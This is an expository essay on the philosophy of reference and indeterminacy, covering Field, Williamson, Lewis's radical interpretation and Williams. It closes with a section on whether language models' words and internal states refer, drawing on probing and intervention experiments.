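Field replies that we sometimes have good reason to suspect indeterminacy in our best current theories. Einstein's theory of gravity uses quantities called tensor fields, such as the Ricci tensor. Physicists generally expect that these quantities make no sense at very small scales and that a future theory will replace them, though nobody yet knows with what. So "the Ricci tensor" probably doesn't refer straightforwardly, but it probably doesn't fail to refer entirely either. Newton's successors were in the same position with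 "mass", except that they had no reason to suspect it.

Field argues that "i" can be indeterminate even though it is certain that "i" refers to i, because "refers" is indeterminate too, and its interpretation must match that of "i". He set this out in *Some Thoughts on Radical Indeterminacy*, in The Monist's *Vagueness* (1998), and again in 2000. An interpretation may let "i" stand for either square root of −1. But because we accept disquotational sentences such as "'i' refers to i", any interpretation that lets "i" stand for one of the roots must also let "refers" relate "i" only to that root.

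Suppose we add "/" and "\\" to our own language, and call the two roots A and B, though these names are no more determinate than "i". There are four acceptable interpretations, since "i" and "/" can each stand for either root, and "\\" stands for whichever root "/" doesn't.

| Sentence | "i" is A, "/" is A | "i" is A, "/" is B | "i" is B, "/" is A | "i" is B, "/" is B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
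| i² = −1 | True | True | True | True | True |
| "i" refers to i | True | True | True | True | True |
| / = i | True | False | False | True | Neither |
| "/" refers to i | True | False | False | True | Neither |
| / = i or \\ = i | True | True | True | True | True |

If "refers" connected "i" with A on every interpretation, the second row would be false in the last two columns, and "'i' refers to i" would have no truth value. But "refers" changes along with "i", so the sentence is true on all four interpretations. Our word is just as indeterminate as the islanders', but this doesn't show when we describe it in our own vocabulary.

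The same device would keep "'Cat' refers to cats" true even if reference were radically indeterminate. An interpretation that assigns cherries to "cat" would also assign "refers" a relation that links "cat" to cherries, so the sentence would be true. Van Fraassen was right that no English speaker can coherently deny the sentence, but a speaker's certainty about it is compatible with both kinds of indeterminacy.

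Field admits that this doesn't yet refute Leeds. It shows how indeterminacy in "i" would spread to "refers", but Leeds can ask what the indeterminacy in "i" is supposed to be. If the disquotational sentences give the whole meaning of "refers", Field can't explain that indeterminacy by saying that nothing settles which root "i" refers to. He therefore needs an account of indeterminacy that doesn't mention reference.

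### Supervaluation and Williamson's argument

Supervaluation, the rule behind the "Verdict" column, seems to provide such an account, because we can use it to define "determinately". A claim is determinately true if and only if it is true on every acceptable interpretation. Suppose Joe has 1.5 million pounds, and ordinary use leaves open whether being rich takes one million or two. Joe is rich on one interpretation of "rich" and not on the other, so he is neither determinately rich nor determinately not rich.

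Timothy Williamson, in work from 1994, is the best-known defender of an argument that there can be no such cases. As Field presents it, the argument has four lines:

- **Line 1.** Joe is rich or Joe is not rich.
- **Line 2a.** If Joe is rich, it is a determinate fact that he is.
- **Line 2b.** If Joe is not rich, it is a determinate fact that he isn't.
- **Line 3.** So one or the other is a determinate fact.

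Line 1 is an instance of the law of excluded middle, the law that for any claim, either it or its negation holds. Lines 2a and 2b seem to mean only that whatever is so is a fact. Line 3 then follows whichever half of line 1 holds. The argument doesn't depend on Joe or on money. One could also use it to show that there was a fact about whether, before Newton, "heavier than" stood for having more mass, or that there is a fact about which root "/" refers to.

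Williamson accepts the conclusion about vague words. He holds that an exact amount of money separates the rich from everyone else, although nobody can know what it is. Field finds this "beyond belief" because it erases the difference between a fact nobody can discover and the absence of any fact. Scientists rely on that difference. Hendrik Lorentz and Einstein agreed that no experiment could show whether two distant events were absolutely simultaneous, but Lorentz thought there was still a fact about it, while Einstein thought there wasn't. There may be facts about the inside of a black hole that nobody will ever learn, but whether Joe is rich doesn't seem to be a hidden fact of that kind.

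Field gives two reasons not to reject line 1 instead. If we deny that Joe is either rich or not rich, the usual rules let us infer that he isn't rich and also that he isn't not rich, which is a contradiction. If we merely decline to assert line 1, nobody can tell whether we think the matter is indeterminate or just don't know that it is determinate. To make clear which we mean, we would need a word like "determinately" anyway.

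So Field keeps line 1 and rejects the second step. The supervaluation rule shows how this works:

| Line | Being rich takes one million | Being rich takes two million | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | True |
| 2a | False: he is rich, but not determinately | True: he isn't rich | Neither |
| 2b | True: he is rich | False: he isn't rich, but not determinately | Neither |
| 2a and 2b together | False | False | False |
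| 3 | False | False | False |

The argument is valid, but it needs 2a and 2b together, and at least one of them fails on each interpretation.

Not everyone who believes in indeterminacy would fill in the last column like this. *Vagueness and Second-Level Indeterminacy* points out that Quine thought some sentences were true on one acceptable assignment and false on another, but still held that every sentence is either true or false. The paper's discussion of vague words starts from this combination of views.

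Field has a different objection to using supervaluation to explain what "determinately" means. The explanation requires us to know which interpretations are acceptable. If the only acceptable one is the correct one, on which "rich" stands for rich people, every claim is determinately true or determinately false. If we also accept the interpretations that aren't determinately incorrect, we are using the notion we wanted to explain.

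A naturalist with a finished theory of reference could avoid this circle. An interpretation would be acceptable if it met the theory's conditions, such as the right causal connections, and those conditions could be stated without the notion of determinacy. But nobody has a finished theory, and disquotationalists don't want one.

### Indeterminacy as a pattern of belief

Field himself proposes to explain what it is to regard a question as indeterminate. Someone who doesn't know how a fair coin will land believes to degree 0.5 that it will land heads and to degree 0.5 that it won't. These degrees add up to 1, as the ordinary laws of probability require. Field thinks that if we suspect that a claim is indeterminate, our degrees of belief in the claim and its negation add up to less than 1, and that the shortfall measures how strongly we suspect the indeterminacy.

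| Claim | Belief that it is so | Belief that it isn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fair coin will land heads | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Sam is rich (we know little about his finances) | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Joe is rich (we know he is a borderline case) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| / = i | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers for Sam come from ordinary probabilities for three possibilities. Suppose the probability is 0.3 that he is determinately rich, 0.2 that he is determinately not rich, and 0.5 that he is a borderline case. Under Field's rule, our degree of belief in a claim equals the probability that it is determinately true. So our degree of belief is 0.3 that Sam is rich and 0.2 that he isn't. But our degree of belief that he is either rich or not rich is 1, because that is determinately true in all three cases. We can therefore keep excluded middle, even though our degrees of belief in its two halves add up to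 only 0.5.

Field can now explain both why Williamson's argument fails and why it is tempting. Applied to Sam, line 1 gets a value of 1, while the conclusion gets 0.5, as do lines 2a and 2b together. We should therefore doubt the conclusion exactly as much as the second step. But people often judge "if A, then B" by asking how far they would believe B given A. We believe to degree 0.3 that Sam is rich, and to the same degree that he is both rich and determinately rich. Our belief that he is determinately rich, given that he is rich, is therefore 0.3/0.3 = 1. On this reading, lines 2a and 2b are both fully believable, but the conclusion no longer follows from them.

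The proposal also answers Leeds. Calling "i" indeterminate means that, if we introduce "/" and "\\", we should believe "/ = i" and "\\ = i" each to degree 0 while being certain that one of them holds. This explanation doesn't mention reference, so a disquotationalist can accept it.

A person might also have low degrees of belief in both a claim and its negation because she has very little evidence. Philosophers often represent such a person by a range of probabilities. Field argues that the lowest values in these ranges don't follow his laws. Suppose a coin is fair and an unrelated claim C has a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. Let B be the claim that the coin lands heads if and only if C is true. The lowest probability is 0.5 for heads, 0.5 for B, 0.1 for both, and 0.6 for at least one of them. Under Field's laws, the last figure would have to be at least 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.9.

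This distinguishes Field's account from one way of representing ignorance, but not from every way. Field mentions that Glenn Shafer had already developed functions with the same laws for purposes unconnected with vagueness. So we can't tell from the numbers alone that someone regards a question as indeterminate, which also requires her to think that there is nothing to find out.

A more serious problem for the naturalist is that the account describes an attitude, while Quine and the earlier Field claimed that certain words *are* indeterminate. Field compares determinacy to objective chance. Nobody can define chance without circularity, but we understand it because we know how beliefs about chances should guide our other beliefs. He thinks the same is true of "determinately".

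The comparison works well for "i" and "rich", since we know these are problem cases. It works less well for "heavier than" before Newton. People then had no reason to suspect a problem, so their degrees of belief presumably added up to 1. We can now regard their question as indeterminate, but our reason is that their use of the expression fitted mass and weight about equally well. That is a fact about use and reference, of the kind Field wanted to explain in the 1970s. Koons (2003), in *Truth and the Absence of Fact, by Hartry Field*, describes Field as moving over twenty-five years from a very strong realism about truth to a position like Quine's. For a naturalist about reference, the later account is best seen as an addition to the earlier one, because it explains what we believe when we say there is no fact, but not which facts are missing.

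### Sets and finite numbers

Field also applies his account to the question of how many real numbers there are. The axioms of set theory allow almost any uncountable size, and Field thinks our words for sets are too indeterminate to settle the matter. This affects how mathematicians work. Someone whose degrees of belief in the possible answers add up to 1 will look for evidence about which is correct, while a follower of Field will think that each answer is worth exploring and that there is no evidence to find.

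Indeterminacy is hard to contain once it reaches mathematics. In other work, Field held that second-order quantification, which generalises about properties as well as objects, is indeterminate, but that our notion of a finite number of things is determinate. Bueno (2005), in *On the Referential Indeterminacy of Logical and Mathematical Concepts*, argues that Field can't hold both views, because only second-order logic can adequately define "finite". If Bueno is right about how "finite" can be defined, Field must either accept that it is indeterminate or find something other than a definition to fix what it means.

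### What radical indeterminacy would cost

Most people find radical indeterminacy impossible to believe, but Williams doesn't think this refutes it, since philosophers have defended other incredible views with good arguments. He also rejects the charge that the permutation argument defeats itself by starting from a correct interpretation and concluding that none exists. The argument needs only the conditional premise that if any interpretation gives every sentence the right truth conditions, so does a permuted version of it.

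Vann McGee raised a subtler difficulty about names. Suppose a permutation exchanges Bella with a kettle. If nobody had made the kettle, "Bella" would refer either to something that doesn't exist or to some third thing. Names would not reliably keep the same bearer when we talk about what might have happened. Williams grants that this is strange. But the evidence that names do keep their bearers comes from the truth conditions of sentences such as "Aristotle could have died at birth", and a permutation preserves those.

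Williams thinks the real problem concerns inference. Take one permuted interpretation on which "Billy" refers to the Taj Mahal and another on which it refers to the Great Wall of China. We can combine them into a third, which follows the first before noon and the second after noon. Every sentence still has the right truth conditions at every moment. So if only those truth conditions matter, no fact settles whether "Billy" refers to the same thing after noon as before.

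An inference takes time, so its words have to keep their meanings while it lasts. Someone who says "It is now five o'clock" and repeats it an hour later has used a valid form of argument, yet the first statement was true and the second is false. Williams concludes that an inference is logically good only if its words refer to the same things throughout. If reference is radically indeterminate, no word determinately refers to the same thing throughout an inference, so no inference anyone makes is determinately good. He considers this consequence too serious to accept.

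Ordinary indeterminacy needn't have this result. Any fact that rules out kettles as referents of "rabbit" may also rule out a word that changes its referent at noon. On Lewis's theory, for example, a constant referent could count as more natural than a changing one.

Williams shows that keeping the same referents is enough to make a valid inference reliable, but it isn't clear that this is necessary. Inferences using "It is now five o'clock" go wrong because the sentence's truth conditions change during the hour. Under the combined interpretation, "Billy is running" has the same truth conditions before and after noon, although its words change their referents. If a valid argument can't lead from truth to falsehood at any single moment, and each of its sentences keeps its truth conditions over time, then it can't lead from truth to falsehood over time either. A follower of Davidson could therefore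 say that good inference requires sentences to keep their truth conditions but doesn't require words to keep their referents.

The same reply covers communication. Williams also applies the combined interpretation to the moment he writes a sentence and the later moment somebody reads it. No fact would then settle whether "Billy" refers to the same thing for writer and reader. But the reader would still learn that Billy is running, since the sentence has the same truth conditions for both.

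Understanding is harder to account for. Many philosophers think that understanding a name involves having some belief about what it refers to. A person can understand "Kilimanjaro" by believing that it refers to a very large mountain in Africa, which is true of every candidate. If reference were radically indeterminate, every object would be a candidate, and a belief true of all of them couldn't distinguish "Kilimanjaro" from any other name. If the speaker had a more specific belief and accepted the theory, she would have to regard that belief as indeterminate. Williams thinks she could avoid this if the interpretation of her thoughts varied with that of her words, as the interpretation of "refers" does with that of "i". Her belief that "Kilimanjaro" refers to Kilimanjaro would then be true however one interpreted the name. But her thoughts would be no more about the mountain than about a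 kettle, so a theory that derives the reference of words from beliefs could not use them to rule out the kettle.

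## Deriving word reference from belief and desire, 1974 to 2020

The permutation arguments raise the question of how the use of sentences alone could give words their referents. Some philosophers think the explanation should start instead with what people believe and desire, and then derive the reference of words from that. A naturalist can accept this approach only if physical facts determine beliefs and desires.

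### Every physical fact about Karl

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, supposes that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, and asks what Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean. These facts are far more than Quine's linguist had to work with, and include the mass and charge of each particle in Karl's body, the light and sound that reach him, his movements, his past, and what causes what.

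Lewis asks how the physical facts determine what Karl thinks, not how anyone could find out what he thinks. He assumes that nothing else could settle what the physical facts leave open, so whatever they leave open is indeterminate. Two Karls who matched in every physical respect, including their histories, therefore couldn't differ in what they believed or meant.

Lewis proposes six constraints on an interpretation of Karl. He takes them from common-sense psychology, because he thinks our concepts of belief, desire and meaning come from it.

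- **Charity.** Karl believes and wants what he ought to, given the life he has had. If his evidence was misleading, he makes the mistakes we would have made.
- **Rationalization.** His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for the way his body moves.
- **Truthfulness.** He and the people he talks to try to utter sentences only when they are true, and expect this of each other.
- **Generativity.** A finite and preferably simple set of rules yields the truth conditions of all his sentences.
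- **Manifestation.** Unless he has a reason to deceive, the sentences he is disposed to utter express what he believes.
- **Triangle.** His beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

These constraints don't require Karl to reason perfectly. Elliott (2023) points out in *Radical Misinterpretation* that common sense expects people to be only roughly rational, so an interpretation can be wrong because it makes Karl too clever.

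### Davidson's starting point and Lewis's

Donald Davidson had a similar project, but he started from language. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), he argues that an interpreter's evidence can't include detailed information about a speaker's beliefs and intentions, so the interpreter has to work out beliefs and meanings together. Her basic evidence is which sentences the speaker accepts as true. *A New Approach to Charity* quotes a passage in which Davidson says that an interpreter could rely on this attitude of acceptance without circularity.

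Suppose Karl says "Ionlay!" when a large yellow dog runs past. The sentence might mean that a lion is present, in which case he is mistaken, or it might also cover large yellow dogs, in which case he is right. His acceptance of the sentence fits both readings. Under Davidson's principle of charity, the interpreter should prefer theories on which Karl is consistent and mostly right by her own standards. She might still conclude that he mistook the dog for a lion if this made better sense of everything else he says.

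Lewis objects that this method relies too much on what Karl says. Most of what people do isn't speech, but it also reveals what they believe. He suspects that Davidson's problem is "severely indeterminate if taken by itself", even if the full problem has a fairly determinate solution. He therefore prefers to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, using Karl's evidence and all his behaviour, and treating speech as just one more way of moving. We then use Karl's attitudes about speech to work out the truth conditions of his sentences.

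Lewis later decided that he had focused too much on Karl as an individual. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) compares Karl with a mass-produced calculator. A certain hardware state stores a particular number in register 17 because of what that state normally causes in calculators of the same model. The state still stores that number in a calculator with a fault that changes the state's effects. Likewise, what Karl believes depends on the normal role of his brain states in people like him. This adds a source of indeterminacy, because it may be unclear which group counts as people like him, and different groups may support different interpretations.

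### One choice, two minds

Karl has two cups in front of him, one of coffee and one of liquid mud. He drinks from the left cup. The usual explanation is that he wants coffee and thinks it is in the left cup, but we can also suppose that he wants mud and thinks the mud is there.

| | Ordinary Karl | Swapped Karl |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the coffee is on the left and the mud on the right | 0.9 | 0.1 |
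| Belief that the mud is on the left and the coffee on the right | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Value of drinking coffee | 10 | 0 |
| Value of drinking mud | 0 | 10 |
| Expected value of the left cup | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Expected value of the right cup | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 |

Both interpretations make the left cup the better choice, and by the same margin. The same would happen in other examples, because an expected value is a sum of probabilities multiplied by values. If we exchange two possibilities in both Karl's beliefs and his desires, we add up the same products in a different order. This is the permutation argument applied to a mind instead of a language. Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, makes the general point that we can reconcile almost any beliefs with a person's behaviour by adjusting the desires, and almost any desires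 by adjusting the beliefs.

Considering what Karl would have done on other evidence doesn't help, at least not by itself. If he had watched someone pour coffee into the right cup, he would have chosen that one, and on the swapped interpretation he would then have believed that the mud was on the right.

But Lewis's constraints also connect beliefs with their causes. In a 1983 passage that Elliott quotes, Lewis says that a state typically caused by round things before the eyes is a good candidate for being the experience of something round. By the same rule, the state that coffee typically causes in Karl is an experience of coffee. Swapped Karl has therefore watched what looked like coffee go into the left cup and concluded that it was mud. To be 0.9 confident of this, he must already have thought that something that looks like coffee is nine times as likely to be mud as coffee. Nothing in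 an ordinary life would give him a reason to think so, and Lewis's demand for reasonable starting assumptions rules it out.

Lewis also limits what people can want for its own sake. For example, a basic craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible. Karl could still want mud as a means to something else, such as curing his stomach ache. But then he has an ordinary desire for health, and we would expect him to lose interest in mud once he learned that it doesn't work.

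Other rivals are harder to exclude. Lewis imagines someone who wants a long life unless she was born on a Monday, in which case she wants to live for an even number of weeks. If Karl knows he was born on a Tuesday, this desire would lead him to act in the same way as the ordinary desire for a long life. Lewis rules out the Monday desire because its content is too unnatural.

### What naturalness constrains

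Stalnaker doubts that Lewis can use naturalness in this way. When we interpret a language, we can require its predicates to stand for fairly natural properties. But if all we have is a pattern of behaviour, there are no predicates to interpret, so it is unclear what the requirement applies to. Stalnaker considers allowing only those belief states that somebody could express in a theory whose predicates all stand for natural properties. He concludes that this would be too weak to stop us from attributing different beliefs and adjusting the desires to compensate. In the example of the two cups, "The mud is on the left" uses properties no less natural than "The coffee is on the left" does.

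Schwarz, in *Lewis on Indeterminacy and Meaning Constraints*, instead reads Lewis as applying naturalness directly to the content of a person's whole state of belief or desire, without requiring an inner language. On this reading, we should prefer an interpretation on which people expect unexamined emeralds to be green rather than grue, whatever form that expectation takes in the brain. Schwarz also stresses that naturalness is only one of Lewis's constraints, and that many of the others concern causes.

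Schwarz's reading fits what Lewis wrote better, since the objection to wanting mud has nothing to do with naturalness. He also doubts that much indeterminacy is left for naturalness to remove, because Lewis requires us to consider other people, actual and possible, who are in the same state as Karl. Some of them were born on a Monday, and if they don't start counting weeks, the state isn't the strange desire Lewis described. Schwarz allows that some indeterminacy may remain. Perhaps no fact settles whether a person intends to add or to "quadd", an operation that differs from addition only for enormous numbers. But he thinks this would be nothing like the indeterminacy Putnam argued for.

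Stalnaker agrees that causes are important, but he thinks they create a problem for Lewis. Lewis wanted a kind of content that depends only on what is inside the thinker, and causal links to coffee extend outside the thinker. A naturalist who doesn't share Lewis's aim can accept these links.

### From beliefs to sentences, and from sentences to words

Suppose the physical facts do determine Karl's beliefs and desires. According to Lewis, a convention among Karl and his neighbours makes "Ionlay!" true if and only if a lion is present. Karl wants to avoid saying it unless a lion is present, and he believes the others want this too. When he hears it, he believes that a lion is present and that the others react the same way. He also believes that they expect all this of him, or at least that they don't expect anything different.

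Every attitude in this list is about the whole sentence. So the convention determines when the sentence is true, but not what the words in a longer sentence refer to, because their referents could be permuted and still fit the same convention.

In 1974 Lewis conceded that it "seems hopeless to deny" that the truth conditions of sentences leave the meanings of their parts open, unless there is some further constraint. Williams (2011) reports in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* that a year later Lewis said he knew no way to make objective sense of the claim that a community uses one grammar rather than another that yields the same truth conditions. Lewis thought the choice depended on our standards for evaluating grammars.

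Lewis also accepted that some indeterminacy arises because no interpretation satisfies all the constraints perfectly, and different compromises are equally good. His example is a compulsive thief, whose desires may be too confused to have one correct description. But he refused to believe that two interpretations could satisfy every constraint perfectly and still disagree about beliefs, desires or the truth conditions of sentences. If someone proved that the known constraints allowed this, he would conclude that we hadn't found all the constraints. Lewis called this a credo, and it isn't an argument, because a naturalist's need for another constraint doesn't show that one exists.

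On Lewis's view of belief, Karl's belief that a lion is on a rock doesn't settle whether his word for lions refers to lions. As Elliott explains, Lewis describes a belief by the possible situations in which it is true, much as we describe temperatures by numbers. Putnam's sentences about cats and cats\* are true in the same situations, so for Lewis they express the same belief. That belief has no separate part that stands for cats, so no word can get its referent from such a part.

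Lewis also had another way of describing beliefs, which does mention particular things. Suppose Karl sees Bernard sneaking through the shadows but can't make out who it is. Karl's behaviour depends on his belief that the person in front of him is sneaking. We can still say that Karl believes Bernard is sneaking, because perception connects his belief to Bernard. Someone who used this perceptual relation to explain what names refer to would be offering a causal theory.

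Naturalness could decide between equally good grammars, but Schwarz again doubts that we need to decide. He is certain that "Kripke" denotes Kripke, but less sure that a systematic theory of English has to assign Kripke to the name, since some other object might serve the theory's purposes equally well. This distinction is useful for linguists, but it doesn't explain what makes "Kripke" denote Kripke, which is what a naturalist about reference wants to know.

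### Williams's layers of representation

Williams's book *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020) keeps Lewis's order but adds a stage before it. As Elliott describes the theory, we must first settle what Karl's experiences represent and which options he is choosing between. We can then look for the beliefs and desires that make best sense of his evidence and choices. Williams explains the facts about perception and action in terms of biological function, so they don't depend on beliefs. Language comes last, and depends on conventions among people who already have beliefs.

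One of Williams's examples shows why options matter. An "option-fatalist" is always certain that the only thing she can do is what she then does. If Karl is an option-fatalist, drinking from the left cup is automatically his best option, because he thinks it is his only one. We then can't tell from his choice whether he prefers coffee or mud.

Elliott thinks that Lewis can exclude this interpretation while working out a person's options and beliefs together, because someone with ordinary evidence who reasoned sensibly wouldn't come to believe that she never has a choice. Williams can't give this answer, because he needs to know the options before he considers the beliefs. Elliott is right that Lewis's method has this advantage. But Williams's order gives a naturalist a firmer starting point, because someone defending the swapped interpretation of Karl can't reinterpret his experiences along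 with his beliefs.

The same order suggests a reply to the permutation argument. If a cat in front of Karl gives him an experience of a cat, a belief he reasonably forms in response ought to be about the cat. An interpretation on which the belief was about a cherry would have him see a cat and draw a conclusion about something else. In the 2011 paper, Williams considers a similar proposal for language, on which conventions connect sentences with contents more finely divided than truth conditions. If speakers conventionally use "A cat is on a mat" to express a thought with a part that stands for cats, the word "cat" can take its referent from that part.

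This reply works only if thoughts have parts, and Lewis believed that common sense doesn't tell us whether they do. Any indeterminacy in perception also carries over to beliefs and words. If biological function doesn't settle whether an experience represents a cat or the cat's surface, it won't settle which of the two the belief and the word represent either. So the reply gives a reason to exclude cherries as the referent of "cat", but it doesn't remove ordinary indeterminacy.

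### Whether "reasonable" assumes what it should explain

Critics have called this approach circular. In Adam Pautz's version of the objection, which Elliott quotes, what Karl believes depends on what he has experienced, so what he experiences can't depend on what he believes. Williams avoids the circle by explaining experience first. Elliott replies for Lewis that there is no circle to avoid, because Lewis defines all mental states together. Each is a position in a network of causes that runs from light and sound to bodily movements. The network can determine experiences and beliefs at once, just as two equations can determine two unknowns even if neither can be solved alone.

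The word "reasonable" raises a different worry, that somebody has to judge that it is unreasonable to want mud, and that judgement must already have a content. Lewis accepts that we apply our own standards and asks whether it would be better to apply standards we don't hold. For a naturalist, the better answer is the one he gave when Putnam called causal theories just more theory. An interpretation has to *be* reasonable, whether or not anybody judges that it is. We can check a proposed assignment of contents to Karl's brain states against a rule that excludes basic desires for mud, without assuming that we already know what he wants.

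On Lewis's simplest version of charity, Karl's desires are reasonable if they are roughly the same as ours. This can't rule out the swapped interpretation if we apply that interpretation to everybody, because then all human beings crave mud and mistake coffee for it, and Karl's desires match ours. Lewis therefore needs to say that mud is a strange thing for anyone to want. According to Elliott, Lewis regards such limits on desire as part of common-sense psychology, and so as part of what we mean by "desire".

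This leads back to Field's point about reference\*, though it isn't circular. We can define desire\*, which connects people with mud whenever desire connects them with coffee. If the rule against mud merely reflects what we mean by "desire", it explains why we don't call desire\* by that name, but not why desire is more important. As with cats and cherries, causes provide a better reason to favor desire, because coffee reached Karl's eyes and tongue and is what he goes back for. So a demand for reasonable attitudes can help us choose between interpretations that fit the causes, but it can't replace the causes.

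### Speakers, standpoints and audiences

One argument from online debates about physicalism is that even a complete physical description leaves out something that reference needs. When someone says "the dog over there", we might try to replace her words with a description that doesn't depend on where she is, such as the dog's coordinates on Earth. But a large enough universe could contain a second Earth, with a dog at the same coordinates. Speakers never make their descriptions long enough to exclude this, and they don't need to. Similarly, a computer that uses the network address 127.0.0.1 always reaches itself, even though every other computer uses the same address for itself. Proponents conclude that reference always starts from a standpoint, and that physics describes the world without one.

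This is a good objection to the view that speakers refer to things through descriptions that fit nothing else in the universe, but it is less effective against naturalism. The dog on the second Earth didn't reflect light into the speaker's eyes, and a physical description of the universe would include that fact. Lewis also accounted for standpoints in his postscripts. If Karl has forgotten who he is, he might believe that he himself is a fool and that Karl isn't. Lewis therefore treats such beliefs as attributing a property to oneself rather than as describing the world from outside.

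One reply in the same debate is that reference is a matter of communication. A speaker has a model of her audience, and she chooses words that she expects will direct their attention to a particular thing. On this view, "the dog over there" refers to whatever the audience in her model would pick out. This explains why she can use a short phrase when her listener can see the dog but needs a longer one on the telephone. It resembles Lewis's account of convention, which also depends on what speakers expect of one another. But her model has to represent both her listener and the dog she expects him to notice. The reply explains how she gets from a thought about the dog to words for it, but a naturalist still has to explain what makes the thought about that dog.

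## What an AI system's internal representations are about, 2023 to 2026

Lewis imagined a complete physical description of Karl. Nobody has ever had one for a person, but engineers have something close to it for an AI system. They can record every number a neural network computes, change any of them and run the network again. The network's developers also have its training data. If such facts determine what an internal state is about, this should be easier to show for an AI system than for a person.

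Most of the research concerns language models, which are networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text. One question is whether the words they produce refer to anything. Another is which of several things a state inside the model stands for. These questions are separate because a model's word "Paris" could refer to the city even if nothing inside the model stood for it.

### Whether a model's words refer

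Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare imagined ant tracks that happen to form the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" with a text message from a student, Luke, that contains the same sentence. Luke's message is about Peano, while the tracks aren't about anyone. The message is false, because Kurt Gödel proved the theorem. All Luke knows about Peano comes from one mistaken sentence he read, so his knowledge can't connect the name with the man. Mandelkern and Linzen use Kripke's explanation, which is that Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

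A common reason for denying that a language model's words refer is that the model receives only strings of symbols, and the form of a string doesn't determine what it stands for. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that people wrote these strings using names that already referred to things, and that this history can fix what the model's words refer to even if the model has no access to it.

The argument works only if the model counts as part of the community. Membership may require the ability to draw the usual inferences, such as from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree". That should be easy for a language model, since these are connections between words. Or it may require intending to use a word as the community does. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have such an intention, but warn against demanding more of models than of children. A naturalist already has to replace such intentions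 with something like a habit of copying, which language models plausibly have. So a naturalist who accepts Kripke's account for people has little reason to reject it for models.

In a footnote, Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model's training data come from many communities, which might make the reference of its words very indeterminate. "Football", for example, stands for different games in British and American texts. They think the same is true of people's words, on a smaller scale.

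Inheritance from human use can't explain what a model's internal states stand for, because nobody has used a pattern of numbers inside a network to talk about rabbits, as people have used the word "rabbit" for centuries.

### Probes and interventions

When a language model processes a sentence, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each piece of the text. A probe is a separate program that researchers train to predict some property of the text from these activations alone. The survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes the usual reasoning that if a probe predicts well, the model has learned information relevant to the property. This is a claim about correlation, like Dretske's about tree rings, and a network's activations may correlate with things that don't affect what it does. Researchers therefore also intervene by changing the activations and observing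 how the output changes.

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers 2025) describes a well-known 2023 experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play Othello, a board game with black and white tiles, and then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the network's activations. Replacing the pattern for a black tile on square e4 with the pattern for a white one led the network to make moves more appropriate to a white tile there. The pattern therefore affected the network's play as well as correlating with the board.

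Probes and interventions can also support different labels for the same state. In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues analysed Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, almost all zero, each produced by one unit. One unit responded mainly to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it, and when the researchers amplified it, the model kept talking about the bridge. But Chalmers notes that other bridges could activate the unit too. Its inputs therefore suggest that it represents a broader category of bridges, even though its effects suggest only the Golden Gate Bridge. Neander and Millikan disagreed about the frog's signal for the same reason.

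### A probe for truth

Suppose researchers want to find a state in a model that represents whether a statement is true. They train a probe on 2,000 statements. Half are true and believed by almost everyone, such as "Paris is in France", and half are false and believed by almost nobody, such as "Paris is in Japan". The probe is right about 95% of new statements of the same two kinds. These results fit "widely believed" as well as they fit "true", because every statement so far would have the same label under either reading. They therefore don't establish that the researchers have found the model's "truth" state.

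| New statement | Is it true? | Do most people believe it? | Score if the state tracks truth | Score if the state tracks popular belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid is in Spain | Yes | Yes | High | High |
| Madrid is in Peru | No | No | Low | Low |
| Bats are blind | No | Yes, let us assume | Low | High |
| Bats can see | Yes | No, let us assume | High | Low |

Another million statements like the ones about Madrid wouldn't help. The researchers need statements like those about bats. If "Bats can see" gets a high score and "Bats are blind" a low one, the state doesn't track popular belief. But several other candidates remain:

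- Encyclopedias say so.
- The model would say so if someone asked it.
- The person who labelled the training statements would call it true.

To separate truth from what encyclopedias say, the researchers would need a case where encyclopedias are wrong. They can't identify one if they take their labels from encyclopedias. This problem doesn't arise for Othello, where anyone can check which tiles are on the board.

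The researchers could also intervene by raising the state's value while the model processes "Bats are blind", then asking it whether bats are blind and whether most people think so. If only the answer about bats changes, the state's effects fit truth better than they fit popular belief. But this result wouldn't separate truth from what the model would say, because the intervention changes what the model says.

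### Experiments on truth and belief

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) showed how easily a probe meant to detect truth can learn something else. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained probes on 6,084 true and false statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and general science. Levinstein and Herrmann did the same with Meta's 60-layer model LLaMA 30b. They trained probes on all topics except one, tested them on the omitted topic, and kept the best of ten. They then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these were true, so guessing would have been right about half the time.

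| Layer | Accuracy on science facts | Accuracy on negated science facts | The same, after more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.810 | 0.373 | 0.601 |
| 56 | 0.821 | 0.373 | 0.568 |
| Last | 0.826 | 0.408 | 0.526 |

For the final column, they trained new probes on data that also included the original science facts and 550 negated statements about companies. This helped only a little.

On the negated statements, a probe that tracked truth should have kept its accuracy of about 0.82, while one that ignored the word "not" should have scored about 0.18, because it would have been wrong about a negated statement whenever it was right about the original. The probes scored between 0.37 and 0.41, which fits neither explanation. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned some other feature that correlates with truth in the training statements. The model may still have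 had a state that represents truth, which a different probe might have found.

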